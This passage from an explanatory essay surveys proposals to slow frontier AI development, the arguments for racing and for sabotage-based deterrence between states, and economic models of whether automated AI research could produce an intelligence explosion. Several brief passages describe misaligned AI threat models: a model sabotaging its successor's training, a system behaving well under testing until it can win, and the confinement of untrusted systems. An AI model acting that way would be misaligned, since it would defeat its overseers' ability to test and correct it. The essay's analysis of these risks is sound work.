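The government could limit which models may help with AI research instead of limiting computing power. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. This slows the loop in which each model helps build the next, and delays the point when a misaligned model is capable enough to sabotage its successor's training. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, which Anthropic treats as normal, a nine-month-old model has about a fifth of the newest model's effective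 compute (9^0.75 ≈ 5.2). If progress were ten times as fast, a nine-month delay would equal seven and a half years of progress at today's rate, so the rule gets stricter as research speeds up. A company could get around the rule by declaring a model finished early and then improving it with better tools and instructions. Its staff could also ask the newest model for help with ordinary programming and use the results in AI research.

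Lifland and colleagues think a cap on risk would be the best rule if regulators could run it well, because the other three rules limit things that are only roughly related to danger. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and the company would have to keep that chance below a limit such as 1% a month. A company with a strong safety case could move faster. Companies would also have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, even if these needed ten times as much computing power.

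A risk of 1% a month is high, since it compounds to about 11% a year (1 − 0.99¹²), close to Christiano's estimate for the coming year. If five companies each ran that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 45%. No one can measure such risks precisely, either. Two honest assessors might differ by a factor of ten, and a company could look for lenient assessors or show them only favourable evidence. Lifland and colleagues warn that this subjectivity also makes the cap more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

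They expect US rules to slow China as well, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods. The effect would be smaller if Chinese companies relied more on their own research.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the non-profit where Lifland and several of his co-authors work, published a much more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It tells the story of "Plan A" year by year. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, just before companies would have fully automated AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The six authors recommend the plan but don't predict that governments will adopt it.

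Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. Plan A estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies would publish all their AI research except the model weights, so that outsiders could look for unsafe practices and dozens of companies around the world could catch up with the leaders. Publishing the research would also make it harder for one company or president to control the only powerful AI.

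Both governments would set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together from the early 2030s. They would favour progress through larger training runs, which inspectors can see, over better algorithms, which are hard to contain. In the mid-2030s, they would stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and use huge numbers of AI systems at that level to work on alignment. People and AI from other companies and countries would watch the systems in guarded data centres. The plan relies on this confinement because the systems may not be fully trustworthy, though its authors accept that confinement would fail against superintelligence.

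Life would still change quickly under Plan A. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work, while a citizens' dividend supports everyone else. A law that took two years to pass would come into force in an economy about four times as large as when it was proposed. Plan A would therefore give alignment researchers much more time than it would give legislators.

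Alexander gives several reasons for not going even slower. He says international agreements often collapse, citing the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might become dangerous after a little more than a decade. Ordinary progress in chips and algorithms would eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous system, and inspectors could no longer find everyone capable of it. A long delay would also leave people exposed to other threats that AI might help counter, such as pandemics.

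If the deal collapsed, the race could resume with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, therefore told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that countries should respond to a collapse by destroying any data centres built since the deal. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Each government would have to believe that the other could and would carry it out.

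For Plan A to work, the two governments must agree in time, dangerous AI must continue to need large numbers of chips, guarded data centres must contain expert-level systems, and about a decade must be enough to solve alignment with those systems' help, though the plan allows the pause to continue if it isn't. Publishing research makes it harder to keep the chip requirement high, because a secret project could use every published improvement. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement also pointed out a political gap in the plan: a US government that took superintelligence seriously might simply take over the AI companies.

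The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo expects about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. On these figures, the chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe is only about 4–17%. A 15% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 0.14% a month, which is still much lower than the example cap would allow. Kokotajlo defends the plan because he considers every alternative worse.

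### The proposal to halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, wants to stop its development. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

Their argument about testing is that developers can safely test a safeguard only on systems too weak to do irreparable damage if it fails. The safeguard then has to work on the first system strong enough to do such damage, and nobody may get a chance to correct a mistake. Kokotajlo adds that a misaligned system that understands its situation may behave well until it no longer needs to, so good behaviour in a test proves less as systems become more capable.

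Shah and colleagues would answer that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, lessons from one should mostly apply to the next. MIRI's supporters can reply that even with small steps, some model will be the first that could defeat its makers. The two sides then disagree about what happens at that point. Developers may see partial failures and recover if safeguards fail gradually, but they may see nothing wrong beforehand if a system can hide its intentions until it can win.

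In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) propose a treaty coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Research that makes verification harder might include methods for training powerful models on a few scattered chips. People could keep using current, safe AI applications. These restrictions would last until AI development could proceed without risking extinction, international instability or catastrophic misuse, which could take decades.

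The ban on research is the sharpest difference from Plan A, which calls for public research so that nobody can gain a secret lead. MIRI's researchers worry more that better methods would let someone build superintelligence where inspectors couldn't find it. Their approach protects a long halt better, but it requires governments to police ideas as well as data centres. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. At least some members of Congress are interested. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

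### Disagreements about speed and timing

The proposals rest on different expectations about the pace of progress.

| Proposal | What its supporters assume about speed | How long they want to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Progress could accelerate rapidly, but nobody can predict by how much | Not specified |
| Amodei's plan | The acceleration has begun, and much more dangerous agents could exist in 6–12 months | Even an extra year or two would help greatly |
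| Christiano's pause | Superintelligence could arrive within a year | Until companies can protect weights and methods |
| Four US rules | No fixed forecast; a full pause makes most sense if catastrophic capabilities are close | Depends on how strictly the government sets each rule |
| Plan A | Full automation of AI research by 2030 without a deal | About ten years, or longer if alignment remains unsolved |
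| MIRI's draft treaty | The danger exists at any speed, but the treaty must come before superintelligence | Possibly decades |

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree most about how much time alignment needs. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused a deal, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing the race.

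Plan A may come too late, because its deal takes effect around 2030 and Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by late 2027. Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Domestic rules can start sooner, but they lose much of their value if China doesn't follow.

Supporters of a slowdown also disagree about whether safety-minded companies and employees should stop work even if their rivals continue. Alexander criticises this strategy, which he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He fears that if no global pause followed, fewer careful people would be left at the companies that built superintelligence. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He adds that they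 differ less in practice than it seems, since both support a global pause.

Grace and Alexander also disagree about how dangerous it would be to stop for too long. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about such a useful technology, so they would probably restart development once it was safe. Alexander worries that societies that hold back technology can become poor and pessimistic and find it hard to recover. A government couldn't use either argument to decide how long to wait, but Grace's is stronger if a catastrophe would be permanent and a delay would not.

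Even someone who doubts that progress will be very fast may accept part of the case for slowing development. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, yet he agreed that the world needs a workable plan. A 20% chance is easily enough to justify building the tools for a slowdown. An immediate pause is a harder choice, because there would be an 80% chance that it delayed AI's benefits without preventing an explosion before 2029.

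## The view that leading countries should keep building, with deterrence and stronger defences

Opponents of a slowdown think it would postpone AI's benefits and do little to reduce its dangers. They want the United States and its allies to stay ahead, use AI to strengthen their defences and deter rivals from trying to dominate others. The US government called it "imperative" to win the race in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Few people hold every part of this view. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, relies mainly on competition between companies, while some national security writers rely on threats between states.

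### The cost of delay

If advanced AI can cure diseases or slow ageing, it will save more lives the sooner it arrives. About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths.

That is a serious loss, but even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh it. A one-year delay that led to 6 million deaths would still be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.07 percentage points (6 million ÷ 8.2 billion people alive). Anyone who opposes delay on these grounds therefore has to believe the risk is tiny or delay would barely reduce it. Some benefits also don't depend on better models. Semafor argues that today's AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped, given enough data centres.

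The economics blogger Noah Smith doubts that delay would reduce the risk much. In a November 2026 Noahpinion post, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that halving the speed of progress would only delay an explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks frightened governments might manage a slowdown but not a halt, because the advantages of better AI are too tempting. He accepts that a slowdown could help alignment research catch up if progress stays steady, but he expects AI to outpace that research immediately in an explosion.

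However, the value of two or five extra years depends on how people use them. Under Plan A, for example, researchers would spend the time studying systems just below the dangerous level. If no amount of preparation could make an intelligence explosion safe, building at full speed would be no safer. Smith's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that a slowdown would be enough than to oppose one.

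In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) objects to a pause because stopping and then resuming from a worse position looks like a blunder. He is more open to pacing, in which governments would adjust the speed of AI development to how well prepared they are. But he warns that nobody has settled how this would work, and that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if nobody develops a good one first.

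### Competition between companies

Zuckerberg wants each company to slow down on its own when safety requires it. In a post on 15 September 2026, he said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He also said Meta had committed most of its computing power to products for people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement". This commitment resembles the limit on computing shares that Lifland and colleagues propose, except that no regulator would enforce it.

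Mark Zuckerberg expects customers to reject agents that don't do what they ask, and courts to punish companies whose systems cause harm. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*. Jensen Huang is chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which would probably sell fewer chips in a slowdown. He likewise considers safety a matter for engineers more than lawmakers, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

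These incentives work best for faults that customers notice. They are weaker when a system does what its user wants but harms somebody else, or when the damage is more than the company could pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cause $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $10 billion. This gives them too little financial reason to prevent the accident.

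Opponents of regulation also worry that it could entrench a few large companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales and 20% at one with $100 million. Chan and colleagues' plan to put the heaviest duties on the most capable developers would reduce this problem, but a fixed limit on the rate of progress could still protect the leading companies.

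Meta's position also makes a voluntary agreement less likely. Forlini (2026) argues in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that the company's arrival among the leaders ended hopes of pacing, because coordination fails if one party refuses to take part. This is a strong objection to a pact between companies but not to a law, which would bind Meta too.

### Competition between countries

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US research group, argues that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI for economic and military reasons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, model the logic behind this position as a prisoner's dilemma. They give a country 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if it alone holds back. Whatever its rival does, a country scores more by racing. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although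 each would get 3 if neither raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes disasters such as a loss of control or a preventive war more likely, even for the winner. Suppose racing alone is therefore worth only 2 points and racing together 1. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half, so each country's decision depends on how far it trusts the other to hold back.

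They accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but doubt that China is certain to. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* similarly cites evidence that Americans have misread China's AI priorities. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race* argues instead that the West has no responsible partner and can avert AI's dangers only by leading. The United States may start the race it fears if it wrongly assumes that China is racing, or fall behind if it wrongly assumes restraint.

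### Accumulated computing power

Some people see steady progress as a safeguard in itself. If developers stop training larger models while factories keep making chips, unused computing power builds up, which researchers call a compute overhang. If the supply tripled every year and developers held back for two years, their next model could use nine times as much computing power as the last one, with no model tested in between. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* compares AI's recent growth to that of the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because computers, modems and telephone lines were already in place.

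OpenAI made this argument in 2023, when Sam Altman wrote that many at the company thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. Supporters expected coordination to be easier then than later, because only a handful of companies, all Western, led the field. They also thought time spent with more capable systems would be more useful, because researchers and regulators could respond to real problems.

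The case for a halt then depends on how much more valuable that later time is. Suppose better chips and better methods each account for half of AI progress, and a six-month halt stops work on methods but not chip production. Chip production adds three months' worth of potential progress during the halt, which developers quickly realise afterwards. Society gains six months now and loses about three later, so the halt does more harm than good only if a later month is worth more than twice as much as a month now. That was plausible in 2023, for the reason Amodei gives against a pause then, but it is less plausible with today's models.

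The argument also supports using existing chips, but not building more as fast as possible, since a larger supply makes a larger jump possible. It counts against a ban that covers only training, but much less against Plan A, which would also limit the supply of chips. A company also cannot simply choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends largely on the technology.

OpenAI never entirely ruled out pacing. In 2023, Altman and two colleagues suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how much capabilities grow each year. OpenAI went further in August 2026 by interrupting its own training, and Mathur reports that Altman supports parts of Amodei's plan.

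### A head start for defenders

A country that keeps building still has to deal with the dangerous capabilities that result. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines and secure software. He preferred defences that don't rely on a central authority. His proposal has much in common with the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but Buterin takes the possibility of superintelligence more seriously.

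Staged access applies the same idea to a single model. The developer gives defenders a new capability before releasing it to the public, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model was too powerful and dangerous for public release, according to a CBS News clip in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra's cyber capabilities are another example.

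Such restrictions help only if defenders use the extra time well. Suppose they find 90% of the flaws in a widely used program, and 80% of users install each fix. Any given flaw then has a 28% chance of remaining open for any given user (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). An attacker who needs only one open flaw will probably find one. But an attack that needs three particular flaws at once works only about 2% of the time (0.28³), assuming each is open independently. Early access is therefore most valuable for systems with several layers of protection.

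The head start ends when another developer releases a comparable model or someone steals the first one. The developer also has to choose who counts as a defender. A large bank can start using a powerful model immediately, but a small hospital may have nobody who knows how.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also deter one another from building superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, published the proposal earlier that year with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

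Proponents of deterrence start from the possibility that a country with sole control of superintelligence could overcome even its rivals' nuclear weapons. Those rivals couldn't trust a promise not to do so, which gives them a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. A country that expects sabotage has less to gain from starting. Rivals would escalate in steps, from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. The original proposal also includes controls on chips and model weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and more domestic chip manufacturing so that a country doesn't depend on factories abroad.

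Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens sabotage beforehand. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that a nuclear attack is a clear red line and that AI development has no equivalent. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing one at a huge group of AI systems developing their successors without people. They add that deterrence can work without exact limits. US generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems to want to test that threshold.

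Deterrence still requires a government to see what its rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres reveal too little, because better methods can matter as much as hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less money and infrastructure than American ones. A rival may also spread its work over many sites, and spying on a project can look like an attempt to steal it.

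False alarms could outnumber real ones even if intelligence agencies were good. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of starting a dangerous project in a given year, and an agency detects 90% of such projects but raises a false alarm in 5% of years without one. Only about 27% of its alarms would be real (0.018 ÷ 0.067), so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a harmless project.

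Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to verify where chips are and inspect data centres, and think the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to allow this. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this reasoning is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can detect only through the inspections. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, which outsiders can see more easily.

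Sabotage may not do enough damage either. Developers can restart training from a saved copy of the model. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A project whose computing power triples every year can replace an 11% loss in under six weeks. An attacker would have to destroy about 89% of the chips to set the project back two years, unless the attacker also cut off the supply of new ones. In simulation exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them.

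Hendrycks and Khoja think data centres and chip supply chains are more fragile than this suggests. They also say MIRI asks too much of the plan. In their view, it can help by making dangerous methods more expensive and delaying superintelligence for some years while states build a more stable arrangement. But if sabotage mainly causes delay, its supporters can't dismiss pacing on the grounds that it only causes delay too.

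The most serious objection is that threats could lead to war. If each country expects to be attacked as it nears superintelligence, each has a reason to strike first. MIRI expects states to threaten targets unrelated to AI if sabotage alone proves too weak. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance provokes the conflict, and that agreed steps give both sides a chance to back down. Their reply is plausible if the two governments talk regularly. Without that contact, leaders who have made a public threat could act on weak evidence to avoid seeming to bluff.

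MIRI's researchers and Hendrycks therefore disagree less about restraint than about how to enforce it. The strategy also has an internal conflict, because deterrence works best if projects stay visible and vulnerable, while protecting model weights from theft may require secrecy and isolation.

### How long a lead must last

A lead is useful only if it lasts long enough to use. In 2025, critics of MAIM estimated that the United States and China were probably only months apart. A six-month American lead would be unlikely to let the United States dominate China at today's pace of research. But if American research became ten times as fast and Chinese research stayed at today's pace, after three months the lead would equal 33 months of progress at today's rate (6 + 30 − 3). The US government would have had only those three months to check that the new systems were safe and decide what to do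 with them.

Racing for a decisive advantage makes most sense if progress is rapid. Steady release and staged access work only if progress is gradual enough for defenders to make repairs before the next model arrives. Deterrence requires enough time for a rival to notice a dangerous project, decide what to do and disable it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the final acceleration to take months or years, which might be long enough, but one critic fears it could take days or weeks.

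Defenders must also gain at least as much from each new model as attackers do. This is more likely in computer security than in biology, for the reasons Chan and colleagues give. If a new capability mainly helps attackers, the country that develops it first also creates the first model worth stealing.

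## Would automated AI research make progress explosive?

AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots from 2023 to 2025, while coding agents can now write and edit entire files. The main factual disagreement behind the five views is how much this feedback loop will speed up progress.

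In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explosion need not follow, because even fully automated research will slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. The paper examines whether acceleration could sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep speeding up without additional people or computing power.

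### The condition for acceleration

Chan and colleagues set out the usual model in a supplement to their paper. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research effort. They write the improvement in software per unit of time as *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate = *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes software improve twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both exponents are 1, researchers must double their effort each time software quality doubles to keep the growth rate steady.

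While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all the research, an algorithm that halves the computing power each AI researcher needs lets a company run twice as many on the same chips, so research effort, *E*, is proportional to software efficiency, *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then a constant times *A*^(λ−β). As the software improves, this rate rises if the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, are above 1 and falls if they are below 1.

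Chan and colleagues take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31 (2^1.40 ÷ 2^1.01), so the next doubling takes 76% as long. After about 8.5 doublings, progress is ten times as fast, and a year's progress at the initial pace takes about five weeks. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for today's software, the next two take 3.4 and 2.6 months, and all 8.5 take about 17 months.

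The two exponents are averages across three fields of AI research, where the central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9. Keeping β at 1.01 and changing only *r* gives quite different waits:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7% longer | Never |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | About 31 months |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | About 17 months |
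| 1.9 | 47% shorter | About 9 months |

The wait also depends on the size of the exponents. Halving both λ and β leaves *r* unchanged but lengthens the wait from 17 months to about 32. This matters because a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, even though they would probably get in each other's way.

However, the calculation starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump when AI takes over the research. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 to do a human researcher's daily work. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than current ones, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor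 of ten.

### Evidence on *r*

The estimates of *r* come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Ho and Whitfill compared how fast software had improved in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models with the number of papers published in each field. If doubling research doubles software quality, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples software quality, *r* is 2.

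The results are very uncertain. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include 1.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Each year, its computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across the field roughly tripled. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending. With growth rates in natural logarithms, *r* comes to 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96, just below the threshold.

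Neither figure is reliable, and either could be too high or too low. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so including it would raise *r*. But computing power grew rapidly in the years the data cover, and some improvements help mainly in very large models. Chan and colleagues point out that *r* would be lower if computing power stopped growing. These estimates make an explosion a serious possibility, but they can't show that it is more likely than not.

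### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and automation doesn't directly provide more chips. If research effort depends two thirds on computing power and one third on labour, the proportions Ho and Whitfill use, doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips raises effort by only 26% (2^(1/3)). The same assumption cuts *r* to a third of its value, from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, so none of the central estimates supports an explosion.

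Nobody knows whether labour can replace computing power in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of their model and got opposite answers. Labour could replace computing power fairly easily in the version that ignored the size of frontier models. When they assumed that experiments have to keep up with that size, labour and computing power became strong complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

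Whether better algorithms allow more experiments depends on how large the experiments must be. Suppose a company has as much computing power for experiments as for its next big training run. If each experiment must use 1% as much as the big run, the company can do 100 experiments, however good its algorithms become. If it can instead learn what it needs from small models of a fixed ability, doubling the efficiency of its algorithms doubles the number of experiments it can do. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, but other ideas work at one scale and fail at another.

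Software progress could still speed up greatly even if computing power is a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a standard economic formula in which computing power and labour are complements. With one common setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If computing power and labour start with equal weight, the ceiling is 2^(1/0.2), or 32, where 0.2 reflects how hard it is to substitute one for the other. If substitution is much harder and this value is 1, the ceiling falls to 2.

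At 30 times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about 12 days. If the acceleration stopped there, an economist could fairly call that a bottleneck, but it would come too late to help lawmakers.

Computing power won't stay fixed either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI also earns money that companies can spend on more chips and data. This wider feedback loop is slower because factories and power stations take time to build, but it could keep progress fast even if gains from software alone tapered off.

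### Data and hard-to-automate tasks

Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028. Developers have partly avoided this shortage in mathematics and programming by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. AI research suits this method well because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. In biology, a comparable test may take weeks in a laboratory.

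Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most economically valuable work. Such a narrow acceleration would probably leave more time to prepare for dangers in biology than in hacking, where a computer can often check quickly whether an attack has worked.

Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people still did the other 10% at their old speed, research would become ten times as fast and then stop accelerating. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot can quickly clear the low branches, but the farmer can learn little from that about how it will manage with the high ones.

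A burst of easy gains, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, could look like the start of explosive progress. Suppose that training has two steps, each of which uses half the computing power. If AI makes one step need almost none, the total falls by about half, but it can't fall much further until someone improves the other step. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes these obstacles, though they acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult.

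### Long training runs

A frontier training run can take three months or more. By the end of the 17-month calculation, software quality doubles about every two weeks, far faster than anyone could train new frontier models from scratch. The calculation therefore assumes that developers find a way around long runs, perhaps by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines what happens if they can't. Ord calls the time for one pass around the feedback loop the "generation time". Many models of an explosion leave it out and treat improvement as continuous. With *r* above 1, such models reach infinite capability on a particular date. In Chan and colleagues' example, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, so the formula must fail soon after progress becomes ten times as fast.

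Ord shows that infinitely many cycles of AI improvement can fit into a finite time only if the generation time, the length of each cycle, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the first cycle takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the cycles together take 24 months. If they take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the number of the cycle), the total grows without limit. It also grows without limit if cycles have a minimum length, which Ord considers very likely.

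Progress could still be faster than exponential. A hypothetical company might need three months for each generation, with the first new model 2 times as capable as the last, the next 4 times, then 8 and 16. After a year, capability on this imaginary scale would have risen 1,024-fold. Long training runs would give the company four opportunities a year to test a new model before using it, but each model would differ more from its predecessor. This would undermine Shah and colleagues' assumption that lessons from one model mostly apply to the next.

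### Trends in what models can do

An explosion in progress should eventually appear as acceleration in measures of capability. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress was slower before 2024, but the new pace has been fairly steady, so the index shows no continuing acceleration so far.

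METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon doubled about every 7 months at first and has doubled about every 3 months since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because developers can't keep rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning once that share is large.

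METR can no longer tell whether this slowdown has happened. It says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in spring 2026 it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. To measure longer horizons, METR would need many tasks that take skilled people days or weeks, and people to complete them for comparison.

Forecasts depend heavily on which trend continues. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, a doubling every 7 months gives a horizon of about six working weeks by mid-2028, while a doubling every 3 months gives about four working years. Chan and colleagues report that some tentative extrapolations put months-long AI research projects within reach by then. But even a model that can finish such a project half the time may fail at the research tasks a company most needs. GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that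 experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* interprets fast benchmark gains as ordinary technological progress. It predicts that AI will become about 95% reliable at many tasks it could once do only 1–5% of the time, while the work around those tasks keeps its usual constraints. That would be a large practical improvement, but it would not produce the extraordinary researcher that many scenarios of explosive progress require.

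### How much faster researchers work

A more direct measure of the loop is the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which was 26% in August 2026. If all the work were equally important and AI only freed people from 26% of it, they could do at most 1.35 times as much (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be larger if AI also does work that nobody had time for, or smaller if it mostly does the less important tasks.

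Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reassess their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. If Anthropic's figure measures roughly the same thing and keeps rising by 5 percentage points a month, as it did from March to August, it will reach 50% around January 2027.

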